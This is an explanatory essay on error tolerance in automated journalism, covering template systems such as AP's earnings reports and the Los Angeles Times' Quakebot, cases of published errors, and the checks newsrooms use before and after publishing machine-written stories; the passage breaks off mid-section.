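# How error tolerance should decide where machines may publish text without a human check

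## What it means to publish machine-written text unchecked

Automated journalism is the production of news stories by software. It began with weather forecasts around 1970, and some news organisations now publish automated stories that no person has read. The best-known examples are the company earnings reports of the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency. In July 2014 AP started using a program called Wordsmith to write short reports on the quarterly results of American companies. Editors read every draft at first, but by 2015, according to Nieman Reports, most of the stories went out on the wire, the feed that supplies newspapers and websites, without an editor reading them first.

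Automated earnings reports are plain. One about Apple, reprinted in Andreas Graefe's *Guide to Automated Journalism* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2016), gives net income of $18.02 billion, or $3.06 a share, compared with the $2.60 that analysts had expected on average. It then compares revenue with forecasts and ends with the share price. A note underneath discloses that software generated the story.

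Software does much less at Bergens Tidende, a regional daily in Norway, and people check much more of what it produces. AI may not write the 15 to 20 stories of their own that reporters there publish each day, but it writes a short version of each finished story. The reporter has to check that version, which takes from a few seconds to a couple of minutes, and then an editor checks it too. Trattner (2026), who directs a research centre that the newspaper helps to fund, describes this process in *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*.

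So a complete machine-written story about a company's profits can be published without anyone reading it first, while two people check a machine-written summary, only a few sentences long, of an article that a person has just written. This is partly because different kinds of software produce the two texts.

### The terms

Wordsmith is a template system, which follows fixed rules to insert values from a data feed into sentences written by people. AP's journalists decided in advance how far a company's profit must fall short of forecasts to count as a large miss, and which verbs may describe it. The program in Bergen is a generative model, a language model that composes text word by word from patterns learned in training. Nobody has fixed its wording or claims in advance, so its summaries can include claims that are not in the article. A statement that the source material or the facts do not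 support is usually called a hallucination.

Unchecked publication means that a text reaches readers without a person having read that particular text first. AP's editors spent months reading drafts and refining the rules, but the stories that followed were still published unchecked because nobody read the individual stories before they went out. A text also counts as unchecked if a second program has inspected it but no person has.

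A correction is a published notice that a text was wrong, together with the right information. A material error is a mistake that would require a correction. The two common complaints about the Bergen summaries are that their grammar is clumsy and that they miss what the reporter considers the main point. Clumsy grammar would not require a correction, so it is a fault of style. A newspaper would probably not print a correction for a missed main point either, so that also counts as a fault of style, though someone who reads only the summary may get the wrong idea of the story.

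Using only a web search, Graefe found thousands of corrected stories from the software that AP uses. The great majority had a mistake such as the wrong home town for a company or the wrong end date for its quarter, but a few had much worse ones. Both kinds count as material errors, so the number of errors alone is a poor measure of the damage.

### Three ways of dividing the work

Under a full check, a person reads every text before release. Bergens Tidende and Montreal's *Journal Métro* both work this way. At *Journal Métro*, the editor-in-chief is the only human employee and verifies each AI-generated draft (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news*).

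Even when a person checks every text, the checks can be cursory. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles in one day under a single byline at Quartz, a business news site. An eight-hour day would leave about nine minutes to write and check each article. Someone presumably saw every article, but it is much less certain that they would have noticed a wrong figure.

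Under a selective check, a person reads only some of the texts, either a random sample or those that a rule or program flags as risky, and the rest go out unchecked. In Arizona, Tucson Daily Brief automatically publishes routine items gathered from other sites' feeds, while its founder edits and fact-checks every draft on town hall business. AP also checked selectively, since its editors kept watching 300 of the companies. A random sample lets a newsroom estimate how often its texts are wrong, but it stops few of the errors. Flagging directs the reader to the texts where someone expects errors, but the newsroom learns little about the others.

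Redazione Zero, an Italian outlet, publishes AI-written stories without a human reading them first. Each morning two AI agents, built on models from different companies, gather news independently. The system then selects and writes stories under a public editorial charter, and separate AI verifiers can block publication. The charter excludes crime and court reporting and limits health coverage. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules and decides on corrections. Readers can challenge an article and get a response within 48 hours. There have been four corrections so far, a number that is hard to interpret without knowing how many stories the outlet has published.

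It is not always clear whether anyone at an outlet checks machine-written text before it is published. In 2026, RuntimeWire, an American technology site, turned a conference transcript into a published story in about six minutes, hours ahead of *WIRED*. In Gizmodo's *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?*, RuntimeWire's founder, Ryan Merket, describes feeding the transcript to a system that "researched, drafted, edited, and fact-checked the story". Merket chose the subject, and every story on the site carries Merket's byline, but a person can do both without reading the text before release. The company's assurance that its pipeline "starts and ends with people" does not make clear whether anyone reads it.

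### Where automated news took hold

The early weather software that Graefe describes took the output of forecasting models, such as wind speed and temperature, and ranked the values by importance, for instance by whether they crossed a threshold. It then assembled a forecast from about eighty phrases people had written beforehand. Financial news agencies adopted the same idea for speed. Thomson Reuters and Bloomberg extract key figures from press releases and insert them into templates to alert their clients. "You can't compete if you don't automate," Reginald Chua of Thomson Reuters told Graefe.

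Automated Insights, which makes Wordsmith, and its rival Narrative Science both began with software that wrote recaps of games, and later sold such software to newsrooms. Baseball suited them because it produces so many statistics. In 2015 AP announced automated stories on college games in the lower divisions, which it had not covered before. Election results are organized much like a league table, with one row for each district and the same columns throughout, and newspapers printed such tables long before software wrote about them.

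The *Los Angeles Times* applied the method to public records and to sensors. Before 2007 its print edition covered only about a tenth of the nearly 1,000 homicides a year in Los Angeles County, usually the most sensational. The newspaper then tried to report them all on a blog, but suspended it in November 2008 because the job was too big for its staff and data. The project came back in January 2010 with short notices that software generated from the coroner's records. Since 2011, another of the newspaper's programs, Quakebot, has turned US Geological Survey alerts into drafts giving the time, place and magnitude of an earthquake. A staff member reviews each draft and clicks to publish. One morning Quakebot's developer, Ken Schwencke, felt the ground shake at 6.27 and had the story online by 6.30.

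Speed explains part of the appeal, but quantity probably explains more. AP had aimed to get 130 words onto the wire within 15 to 20 minutes of a company's announcement, and Wordsmith could deliver up to 500 words in as little as one minute. AP's staff had written about 300 earnings stories a quarter. By late 2015 the total was above 4,000, and 57% of the companies had received no AP coverage before the automation, according to Nieman Lab's *The AP's automated coverage of the stock market increases trading* (2016). Without automation, AP would probably not have covered those companies.

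Graefe used cases like these to identify the conditions under which automation works. The data must be clean, accurate and structured, which in practice means they fit in a spreadsheet. The topic must be routine, so that rules written once can be reused for thousands of texts. Readers must care more about getting the facts quickly than about how the text is written. The text must also require little interpretation, because this kind of software can report what happened but cannot establish why.

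AP ran into two of these limits. Its college sports project proved harder than expected because coaches often enter the game statistics and nobody verifies them strictly. The limit on interpretation showed in a story about FedEx. Wordsmith's version reported a quarterly loss of $895 million and results below forecasts. An AP reporter wrote a separate story explaining that revenue had fallen because of lower fuel surcharges, a strong dollar and a change in accounting. AP could not get such details into structured form fast enough, so the automated story left them out.

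Graefe's conditions for automating a text do not settle whether someone should read it before publication, because clean data and fixed rules make errors rare but don't affect how much harm a published error does. Earthquake alerts meet the conditions about as well as earnings reports do, yet the *Los Angeles Times* had a person check every alert before publication, while AP published most earnings reports unread. The homicide notices also meet the conditions, but a wrong detail about a homicide victim is a different sort of mistake from a wrong date for the end of a fiscal quarter.

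### Generative models in newsrooms in late 2026

A generative model can write from a transcript, a press release or a finished article instead of a spreadsheet, so it can cover subjects that templates could not. But it also lacks the restrictions that kept template errors rare.

Most newsrooms still use AI to help with the work rather than to write finished stories. In a 2026 global survey described in Press Gazette's *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms* (2026), 78% of respondents used AI for transcription and translation, and only one in ten used agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, found that 56% of British journalists used AI at work at least once a week, but only 16% used it at least monthly to generate parts of articles, such as headlines. Even so, nearly 10% of the news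 in American newspapers contained at least some AI-generated text, according to an October 2025 finding by University of Maryland computer scientists cited in AllSides' *How News Sources Are Using AI* (2026).

Large news organisations promise full human checks. *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) reports that journalists at Reuters verify all AI-generated content before publication, that the BBC requires human review, and that the *Guardian* limits AI to support tasks such as transcription. The comparison is based on Jalalian Ebrahimi's *Balancing Automation and Accuracy* (2026), which draws on public documents, trial evaluations and industry reports, so it is a better guide to policy than to daily practice. The promise is also getting harder to keep. Human oversight remains the main safeguard, according to the Reuters Institute's *From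 guidelines to architecture* (2026), but much of the extra work appears to fall on already overworked editors.

Newsrooms built around AI agents from the start are few and small. Abu-Fadel cites a database that lists about 30 of them worldwide, and several keep a person involved. At Moj Kraj in Croatia, which covers more than 124 localities, only 20 to 30 of roughly 100 daily drafts score high enough for publication. These outlets show that generated news can be published unchecked, but Abu-Fadel's account includes no independent audit of their accuracy, so the error rate is unknown.

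### The question

A newsroom that has a machine-written text in hand can publish it unread, pay for someone to read it first, or drop it. How often may texts of a given kind be wrong before publishing them unread stops being the best of these choices? That highest acceptable rate is the error tolerance for that kind of text. Five quantities bear on the decision:

- The error rate, p, is the share of texts of one kind that contain a material error before any check.
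- The loss, L, is the average cost of one published material error to everyone who bears it, including readers and the people in the story.
- The checking cost, c, is the cost of checking one text before publication.
- The catch rate, d, is the share of material errors that a check finds.
- The benefit, B, is the value of publishing a text, compared with publishing nothing.

This makes the practices in Bergen and at AP look less odd. In Bergen c is very small, because the reporter already knows what the article contains, and the same knowledge ought to make d high. A check that takes so little effort can be justified even when the error rate is low. AP had thousands of stories a quarter and no reporter who already knew the figures, so checking every story would have taken far more work, and the template's rules kept p low.

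Even a 150-word report on an obscure company may have some value to readers, so B should not be overlooked. Nieman Lab describes a study by Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu of companies that AP began to cover only after it automated. The study found that the coverage increased trading in the companies' shares and made them easier to buy and sell. AP cooperated with the research, so the result calls for some caution, but it suggests that investors were using stories that no editor would have had time to assign.

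## How template systems write news and how they go wrong

A template system can produce thousands of stories a quarter because people have already written almost all of the text. *Automated Content Production* (Diakopoulos, 2019) compares the simplest programs to Mad Libs, a game in which players fill in the missing words of a printed story. More complex programs can conjugate verbs, vary their wording and rank facts by importance.

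The program first receives the data and checks whether they contain anything worth a story. Engineers usually describe three stages of writing after that. In document planning, the program selects facts and puts them in order. In microplanning, it picks the words and sentence forms. In realization, it applies the grammar, so that verbs agree with their subjects.

### From a row of data to a sentence

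Quakebot, the earthquake program at the *Los Angeles Times*, is simple enough to follow from start to finish. On the morning of 17 March 2014, the US Geological Survey (USGS) sent its subscribers an email alert with one labelled value on each line. A few lines of code by Ken Schwencke, Quakebot's developer, split each line at the colon and stored the values as a row in a database. Four of those values supplied most of the first sentence of Quakebot's story.

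| Value in the alert | What the rules do with it | Words in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude: 4.7 | Copy it | "magnitude 4.7" |
| Depth: 8 km | Look it up on a USGS scale of depths | "shallow" |
| Local time: 17 March 2014, 06:25:37 | Convert the date to a weekday and the hour to a part of the day | "Monday morning" |
| Nearest place: 5 miles north-northwest of Westwood | Drop the direction and spell out the number | "five miles from Westwood" |

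The program then checks whether the earthquake is large enough to report. Schwencke and the newspaper's editors had set the minimum magnitude in advance at 2.5 in Los Angeles County, 3.0 in the rest of California, 4.5 in the rest of the United States and 6.0 anywhere else. Westwood is in the county, so the magnitude 4.7 earthquake qualified. A magnitude 2.4 earthquake gets no story, however many people felt it.

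Quakebot's single template fixes the choice and order of facts. Depth and magnitude come first, then the day and place, then the exact time. The program can add a count of recent nearby earthquakes, calculated from its own database. Choosing and ordering facts takes more work in software for elections or sport. Diakopoulos mentions election programs that check whether a win is a statistical aberration, and sports programs that search for an angle, such as a team coming out of a slump.

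In the last step, the system corrects the grammar. It writes "miles" after "five" but would write "mile" after "one", and for a deeper earthquake it would write "An intermediate-depth" instead of "A shallow". The finished story began, "A shallow, magnitude 4.7 earthquake was reported Monday morning five miles from Westwood".

Stories about opinion polls need more calculation. *Computational Campaign Coverage* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2017) describes how Andreas Graefe and colleagues automated coverage of polls and forecasts for the 2016 American presidential election. Their software used data from PollyVote, a site that combines election forecasts. It copied each candidate's share from the data row, but it had to calculate the lead and whether that lead was statistically significant. To test significance, it added and subtracted the margin of error for each candidate and checked whether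 the two ranges overlapped.

Suppose Clinton has 48%, Trump has 38% and the margin of error is three points. Clinton's range is 45 to 51 and Trump's is 35 to 41, so the program may call the lead significant. If the margin were six points, the ranges would be 42 to 54 and 32 to 44. Because these overlap, the program would have to use a different sentence.

The software has only the row of data and the rules, so it never compares its sentence with the world. The 4.7 in the Westwood story, for instance, was a preliminary figure that Quakebot copied correctly and seismologists then changed. Graefe gives the magnitude as 4.4 in *Potentials*, a chapter of the Tow Center's guide to automated journalism.

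### An earthquake from 1925

That revision did no harm, but a later alert got an earthquake's date wrong by almost 92 years. At 4.49 pm on 21 June 2017 the USGS announced a magnitude 6.8 earthquake ten miles west of Santa Barbara, and Quakebot turned the alert into a story. The earthquake had happened on 29 June 1925 and killed 13 people.

The mistake began when researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) corrected the location of the 1925 earthquake in the USGS database, after a seismologist in Santa Barbara told the USGS it was wrong. Route Fifty's *Automation error sends tremors through California* cites Egill Hauksson, a Caltech seismologist, as saying that they entered the change correctly. But the notification software relied on Unix time, which counts seconds from the start of 1970, and "1925 wrapped around in the software and became 2025". The software treated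 the revised record as a new earthquake and emailed the subscribers.

According to an early GantNews report, Justin Pressfield of the USGS said that "they clicked the wrong button", and a Caltech spokeswoman said that a seismologist had set the year to 2025. The USGS instead attributes the change of year to its software in *Errata for Latest Earthquakes*, its public list of serious mistakes. The software explanation fits better with the false earthquake's absence from the USGS website, where a wrong year in the database would presumably have appeared.

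There were good reasons to doubt the alert. It was dated eight years in the future. Nobody reported feeling an earthquake, although millions of people would have felt one of that size, as CBS News' *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report* pointed out. Such alerts also carry a standard warning that no seismologist has reviewed them. Because of the date, few news organisations acted on the alert, according to BBC's *California earthquake alarm sounded*. A rule rejecting future dates would also have stopped Quakebot, so the mistake came from a missing rule as well as wrong input.

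It is less clear whether a person read the story before it was published. In a statement to iMediaEthics, the *Los Angeles Times* said that an editor usually reviews such stories, but this does not show that anyone did so that day. The newspaper noted in its update log at 4.55 pm, six minutes after the alert, that the report was wrong, so any review must have been quick. SCEC (2025), an earthquake research centre, describes the same procedure as still in place.

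The editor's check certainly failed in an earlier incident. Over two days in May 2015, waves from deep earthquakes off Alaska and Japan reached sensors in Northern California, and the automatic system there mistook them for local earthquakes. The *Los Angeles Times* published Quakebot stories about three of these false earthquakes because, Graefe writes, the editor trusted the algorithm. A seismologist quickly deleted the false events, but a separate fault in the distribution software kept the deletion notices from reaching subscribers.

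The USGS accepts some false alarms so that it can report earthquakes quickly. In its experience, stricter quality standards also hold back reports of real earthquakes, so it releases most reports of American earthquakes automatically and removes the false ones afterwards. A newsroom that builds on such a feed therefore takes on an error rate that another organisation chose for its own purposes. One reason Schwencke gave for saving Quakebot's stories as drafts was that the USGS sometimes sends a burst of alerts and immediately retracts them.

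### Netflix after the split

A story can also be wrong when nobody has entered a wrong number. In July 2015 Netflix reported a quarterly profit of $26.3 million, better than analysts had expected. AP's automated story carried the headline "Netflix earnings miss Wall Street forecasts" and reported that Netflix shares had fallen 71% since the start of the year, when they had more than doubled.

Netflix had just split its stock seven for one. Shareholders received six new shares for every share they held, so the share price dropped to about a seventh while the value of each holding stayed the same. The price was around $700 on the Tuesday and about $98 on the Wednesday, according to Business Insider's *Humans*. A fall of 71% to $98 implies that the software started from a price of about $338. But one share from the start of the year had become seven, worth 7 × $98 = $686, or slightly more than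 twice as much. The software calculated the percentage correctly but didn't adjust the earlier price for the split.

The error in the headline probably had the same cause. Netflix earned 6 cents a share, and the story compared this with a forecast of 32 cents. According to Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?*, analysts had apparently made that forecast for the shares before the split, and other outlets used an adjusted figure of 4 cents. The rule for choosing between "beat" and "miss" worked as intended, but it chose "miss" when Netflix had beaten the adjusted forecast.

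Graefe blames an algorithm that made no allowance for the split. Splinter said the data feed might still have contained the old forecast, which would make the feed at least partly responsible. Lou Ferrara, the AP's vice president for business news, did not yet know the source of the error that day. Either way, a rule could have prevented the error. The data supplier could have adjusted the older figures, or the program could have held back a story reporting such an extreme fall, with the kind of filter newsrooms now build in. Stock splits are routine, but the people who write the rules have to anticipate them.

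A missing rule can also produce a misleading story in which every figure is correct. In February 2016 AP reported a 30% fall in revenue at Telaria, a small company that sells video advertising technology. Telaria had restated part of its revenue, so the two revenue figures being compared did not measure the same thing. Roush (2018), in *How automated earnings stories may miss the news*, reports that Andrew Posen, Telaria's head of investor relations, thought the story lacked context but was not incorrect. AP would have had nothing to correct, so this was not a material error, and a count of corrections would miss it. According to Lisa Gibbs, AP's business editor, problems arise with complicated company stories. Common causes are mergers and figures that companies calculate outside the standard accounting rules.

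### The missing mascots

In August 2023 the American newspaper chain Gannett began publishing automated reports on high school games. The software came from LedeAI, whose co-founder, Jay Allred, explained in On the Media's *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle* that it was a template system, though headlines had called it AI. It took results from ScoreStream, where fans often submit scores. It then sorted each game into a scenario, such as a blowout or a late comeback, and filled in a text that someone had written for that scenario.

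On 19 August the *Columbus Dispatch*, a Gannett paper, published a report on a 2–1 soccer match between Worthington Christian and Westerville North. The opening sentence contained variable names, in capitals and double brackets, instead of the winning and losing teams' mascots. KSL's *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles* and Fox News both reproduced the sentence. Allred blamed bugs in custom code that LedeAI, a small company, had worked hard to get ready for the launch. Nothing stopped the program from publishing the sentence when the mascots were missing.

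Leftover brackets ought to be the easiest fault for software to catch, because a program can search a finished story for them without knowing anything about soccer. The PollyVote software had filters that stopped it from generating any text when they detected missing data.

The missing mascots probably misled nobody, so this famous failure barely counts as a material error. Much of the mockery was about style, particularly the phrase "close encounter of the athletic kind". Gannett's papers had run dozens of the reports over several days by the time the *Dispatch* paused the program, according to Axios' *Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program* (2023).

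Allred said that a person had written every word and comma in LedeAI's database, that another person had checked it and that someone had then checked it again. Checking the sentences could not prevent the mascot error, because the bug was in the code that filled them in. It also did not stop the "close encounter" phrase, which a person had written.

### Nearly 22,000 posts about an election

Incidents like these get attention because they are funny or alarming, so they are a poor guide to what usually goes wrong. PollyVote is a better guide because Graefe's team described its routine problems.

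From April to November 2016, PollyVote published 21,928 automated posts in English and German, roughly a hundred a day, and nobody read them all. Posts that described a single poll were easy to automate because each used only one row of data. But the team also wanted to compare each poll with the latest average, earlier results from the same poll, past elections and other forecasting methods, and to publish similar posts about each of those methods.

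The system grew to more than 150 sentences. Most had three variants, and all existed in two languages, which made close to 1,000 sentences. It also had 442 "properties", the rules that connect the data to the text. The system could word a short passage in about a million ways, far more than anyone could read in advance.

Each comparison required data from another source and more rules to handle them, which Graefe found often made new errors more likely. The team had also tried to write general sentences that would work in many types of post, which added complexity and spread the same mistakes across those types. Eventually even small changes required a programmer from AX Semantics, the German company that supplied the software. Graefe concluded that they should have got one type of story right before starting the next. Adding a second language caused much less trouble because the rules stayed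 the same, which suggests that the errors came more from the rules than from the amount of text.

The most common source of errors was the data. The program collected forecasts automatically from various websites, and this could go wrong if a site was unavailable or changed how it presented the figures. Some posts then failed to appear, while others contained errors until someone found the cause. That could take a while because the fault might be in the original data, the transfer or the text rules, and different people were responsible for each.

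Graefe describes the error rate in the posts as high, especially in the early months, but the team did not measure it. The team could not check all of the nearly 22,000 posts, but a sample would have given a reasonable estimate. If 10% of the posts contained an error, carefully reading 400 chosen at random would probably have put the estimate within three percentage points of the true rate. Without such a count, the finding that most errors came from the data is also only the team's informed impression.

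### Did AP's software make fewer errors than its reporters?

Ferrara told Graefe that automation had reduced the error rate in AP's earnings stories from about 7% to about 1%, mostly by eliminating typos and transposed digits. Others made the same claim without figures. Philana Patterson, the AP editor who oversaw the project, said in a January 2015 interview in White's *Automated earnings stories multiply* that AP had "far fewer errors" than when its staff wrote the stories. Automated Insights, the software company, used the same words in its press release *Automation Helps AP Publish 10 Times More Earnings Stories*. AP's Francesco Marconi told AdExchanger there had been "a reduction in error rate", and Gibbs told Diakopoulos that the rate was lower than with human reporters.

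All of these people worked for AP or for the company that sold it the software. They may be right, but AP never published the count behind Ferrara's percentages, so outsiders cannot tell how many stories the count covered, over what period, who looked for errors or what they treated as an error.

The definition of an error matters here because a misspelled word is usually a fault of style, while two transposed digits in a profit figure are a material error. If most of the original 7% were misspellings, material errors may have fallen much less than the drop from 7% to 1% suggests.

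The stories had changed as well. AP's reporters had presumably covered the companies of most interest to readers, and the software added many obscure ones. If AP counted errors by counting corrections, some of the new stories may have seemed accurate only because too few people read them to notice the mistakes. Reporters also tried to explain results, as in the FedEx story, which gave them more chances to make a mistake than an automated story that left out the explanation.

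If Ferrara's percentages are right, the number of AP stories with errors would have risen even as the error rate fell from seven percent to one percent. Seven percent of the 300 stories that reporters used to write each quarter is 21. One percent of 3,000 is 30, and one percent of the 4,700 stories that Ferrara expected by the end of 2015 is 47, more than double the 21 from before.

Graefe's opposing evidence, a web search that turned up thousands of corrected stories, is not conclusive either. By the end of 2015, AP had automated its earnings stories for about six quarters, at no more than 4,700 a quarter, or at most about 28,000 in total. A 1% error rate would mean fewer than 300 faulty stories. But the same correction can appear in a search many times because newspapers and websites republish AP's stories, and the results could also include corrected stories from Automated Insights' other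 customers.

Ferrara's claim is plausible for clerical errors, because software that copies a number from a database does not mistype it or get tired during earnings season. Diakopoulos accepts this but adds that automation brings different errors, caused by missing data or by context that the rules don't cover. The Netflix story gives reason to doubt Patterson's claim that, by January 2015, practically the only remaining cause of error was a number that someone had entered incorrectly at the start. The story appeared six months later, and nothing suggests that anyone had mistyped a figure.

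### One fault, many stories

When Splinter asked about Netflix, Ferrara replied that if the software had pulled in the wrong numbers, it would be "no different than when a human makes an error". That is true for someone reading that one story but not for the newsroom, because a fault in a template is likely to affect other stories.

A template system repeats a mistake whenever the data meet the same conditions, whereas a reporter who transposes two digits in a story about one company will probably get the next company right. Errors that tend to occur together, as the template system's do, are called correlated. Micah Loewinger of On the Media searched the Richland Source website and found more than 140 stories from 2023 with "close encounters of the athletic kind" or a similar phrase. Diakopoulos describes a British project, RADAR, in which four writers produced fifteen templates a week,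 each able to generate 250 local versions of a story. A wrong sentence in one template could appear in all 250 versions.

An average error rate hides this difference. Suppose a newsroom publishes 4,000 stories a quarter and on average 1% are wrong. If the errors are independent, as a reporter's typos more or less are, there will be about 40, usually between 28 and 52, each with its own cause. Now suppose the only fault is a template that mishandles stock splits. If 1% of the companies split their stock, there are again 40 wrong stories, all with the same cause. In a quarter without any splits there are none, so an error rate measured then would not reveal the fault.

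The same pattern makes template errors easier to remove. An editor who reads 100 of the 4,000 stories at random has a nearly two in three chance of seeing at least one of the 40 bad ones. Fixing an independent typo in that story leaves the other 39 wrong, but the editor can trace the stock-split error to the missing rule, and a single repair prevents it in every later story. AP benefited from this in 2014, when its testing turned up what Patterson called "a fair number of errors" and the software company and data supplier helped remove the causes. Allred said that removing the ridiculed phrases was "as simple as taking them out" of the database.

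Fixing a system's rules does not correct the stories it has already published. PollyVote's team fixed its rules but deliberately left the faulty posts online so that visitors could follow the system's development. That was reasonable for a research project, but a news agency would have to find and correct each affected story. Repairs also add rules, and PollyVote's experience suggests that more rules can bring more errors.

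Wrong input is harder for a newsroom to handle, because the cause is often in someone else's system. It can also reach many outlets at once. The 2017 earthquake alert set off dozens of automated tweets, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Twitter, newsrooms quiver over false alarm about massive Calif. quake* (2017). Comparing the tweets would not have exposed the error, because they all came from the same alert. The USGS said it would modify its notification software to prevent that type of error, but in 2020 it sent two more false alerts for other reasons.

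## The controls newsrooms built around automated stories

A newsroom can choose which data feeds to use and how its software handles strange values, even though it cannot repair another organisation's feed. These controls apply to the data and the software instead of the individual story, so they take little staff time per story. Lisa Gibbs of AP told Diakopoulos for *Automated Content Production* that AP's staff spent about two hours a month tracking stock splits, moved headquarters and similar changes. Over a quarter, that comes to about six seconds for each of 3,700 stories, whereas reading every story for two minutes would take more than 120 hours.

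### Vetting the feed

In *An Ethical Checklist for Robot Journalism*, Kent (2015), then AP's standards editor, advised editors to first ask how accurate the underlying data are. Kent thought figures announced by companies, stock exchanges or governments were probably safe to automate, provided someone regularly checked that they were arriving properly. Scores that fathers send in from their children's soccer games would need some further assurance.

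AP gets its figures from Zacks Investment Research, whose analysts compile them from regulatory filings, share prices and press releases (Roush, 2015, *How automation helps the AP write earnings stories*). So people handle the numbers in AP's unchecked stories, but they work for another company and finish before the story is generated.

Vetting keeps out careless suppliers, but even a source as authoritative on earthquakes as the USGS can make a mistake. It also requires someone to check who the supplier is. In 2026 Meridian Strategies got invented polls into coverage of the Wisconsin Senate primary, the Nevada governor's race and the Los Angeles mayoral primary, according to the Center for Political Studies at the University of Michigan. Meridian later called this a "short-term social experiment". Template systems were not to blame, but a program like PollyVote's would have been no more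 likely to detect the fake polls, because invented percentages can look normal. A list of approved pollsters would have kept them out.

### Would a simple check have stopped Quakebot and Netflix?

When a row of data arrives, the program can compare each value with limits people set in advance. A rule against future dates would have stopped Quakebot's 2017 story, but it would not have stopped it if the alert had kept the correct year, 1925. A safer rule would accept only earthquakes from, say, the last hour.

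The three false earthquakes of May 2015 would have passed even that rule, because their times were current and their magnitudes, from 4.8 to 5.5, were possible for California. The program needed evidence from outside the feed, and Graefe's guide in the Columbia Journalism Review suggests Twitter. The USGS was already publishing the number of tweets per minute that contained the word "earthquake" in several languages. It reported zero for the false alarms and 56 a minute for the real earthquake off Japan.

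Graefe proposed that Quakebot publish automatically when the number of local tweets passes a threshold. This need not cause much delay, since the first tweets about a 2014 earthquake in the Napa Valley appeared minutes before the official alerts. But the rule would also hold back a report of a real earthquake in an empty desert. To stop the false alert in 2017, it would have had to ignore the automated tweets that repeated the alert.

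AP checks share prices for extreme values, and Diakopoulos gives the example of a stock that drops by 90%. If that was the limit in 2015, the Netflix story would have passed, because its false fall was only 71%. A limit of 50% would have caught it, but would also have flagged every company whose shares really had halved since January. Applying the 50% limit to the change since the previous day would work better, because the split made Netflix appear to fall 86% overnight, which real share prices very rarely do.

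A calendar of stock splits would be more reliable still. On 23 June, *Netflix announces 7-to-1 stock split* (Kokalitcheva, 2015) reported that the split would take effect on 14 July and that the new shares would start trading on 15 July, the day Netflix announced its results. AP therefore had three weeks to enter a date that would have held the story for an editor.

The timing of the split may explain why the software failed. Apple had also split its shares seven for one, in June 2014, but AP's automated story of January 2015 reported a 39% rise in its share price over the previous twelve months. Without an adjustment for the split, the story would have shown a fall of about 80%. The system therefore handled an older split, presumably because someone had adjusted the earlier prices by then, but not one that had just taken effect.

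This is a reason to hold such a story instead of having the program divide the old figures by seven. If the supplier has already adjusted them, the program will adjust them again, and a forecast of 4 cents a share will become about half a cent.

AP seems to have dealt with the problem since. Netflix split its stock again in November 2025, ten for one. AP's automated report on the next results, *Netflix* (2026), used a forecast of 55 cents a share, and Netflix's *Q4 25 Shareholder Letter* gives actual earnings of 56 cents. Without an adjustment for the split, the forecast would have been about $5.50, and earnings would have appeared to fall far short of it.

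AP has also dropped the sentence about the change in the share price, which, whatever its reason, removes one possible source of error. The sentence appeared in Associated Press' *Netflix beats 2Q profit forecasts* (2016) but not in Associated Press' *Netflix Q2 Earnings Snapshot* (2026).

Limits and calendars don't catch a value that is wrong but plausible. In that last story, Netflix earned 80 cents a share and analysts had expected 79. If the feed had given 78, Netflix would have appeared to miss expectations, and no sensible limit would have flagged the number. Diakopoulos suggests that a hacker could alter earnings figures this way to profit from investors' reactions.

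### Unusual events

After long discussions, the Norwegian News Agency decided that its football software should write nothing about exceptional matches. The rule protects against using a template in a situation that its writers had not imagined. The agency gives up the benefit of that story, B, to avoid the risk of an error.

But the program can only detect what is in the data. Diakopoulos imagines stadium rafters collapsing during a soccer match. If the data contained only an ordinary score, the program would write a routine match report.

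Withholding a story also leaves a gap where readers may most want one, so it works best with an alert to a reporter. Klackspark, a Swedish site about local soccer, publishes automated match reports and alerts its reporters when the software detects something unusual. When a girl scored ten goals in one game, a reporter phoned her, and the article became one of the most read on the site that week. Ten goals could just as easily have been a typing error. Extreme values are usually either mistakes or news, so it makes sense for a reporter to phone and check.

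AP's software can alert an editor too. An alert prevents an error only if the story is held until the editor responds. Otherwise, it only helps the editor correct the error sooner. The editor also needs something to compare the story with. Quakebot's drafts needed an editor's approval in May 2015, and the editor approved three false ones. A count of zero tweets next to the draft would probably have been more useful than another request to check it.

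### Duplicate systems and stop switches

Some financial news leaves no time for alerts. Reuters sends traders headlines such as "IBM missed expectations by 0.12: 3.02 versus 3.14", which would be less valuable if they had to wait for a person to read them. AP's earnings stories are less urgent and may go out five minutes to an hour after a company's announcement. For its fastest uses, Reuters has double and triple redundancy, with spare or duplicate systems, and in some cases a person can also take over.

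A spare system keeps the service going when the first one crashes, but it does not make the output more accurate. Improving accuracy requires two programs that do the same job separately and publish only if they agree. Suppose each misreads one press release in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about once in 10,000 releases, and even then they will seldom produce the same wrong number. But if both use the same unadjusted forecast, they will agree and publish the error.

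When a fault gets through, someone has to stop the system quickly. Kent warned that one problem could produce thousands of wrong stories. The damage depends mostly on how long the fault goes unnoticed. If a system publishes 100 stories an hour and a fault affects one in ten, it publishes five bad stories in half an hour and 240 in a full day. Gannett paused its sports reports only after several days.

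A newsroom could set the software to stop automatically when, for example, the checks hold back more than five stories in an hour. That many companies could report unusual results in an hour, but a broken feed is more likely. The automatic stop would still miss any fault that the checks do not detect.

### How AP moved to unchecked publication

AP started testing automation in December 2012, about a year and a half before any of the stories reached readers, according to *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold*. Doll (2015), in *The AP Considers Ethics of Robot Journalism with Automated Insights*, quotes Kent as saying AP spent close to a year running stories through the software and making adjustments. The Norwegian News Agency went through at least 70 or 80 versions of its football software before using it publicly.

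AP's first automated earnings stories appeared on its wire around mid-July 2014, after a person had checked each one. Lou Ferrara told Beaujon in *AP's robot-written stories have arrived* that "the tap isn't fully open yet," and that some stories had gone out exactly as the software wrote them while others had a few bugs.

Five reporters worked on the project. During the trial, journalists compared the automated stories with the companies' press releases and looked for everything from spelling mistakes to wrong calculations. This was a much stronger check than reading the story alone, because a reader without the press release can spot an absurd profit figure but not one that is wrong by a tenth.

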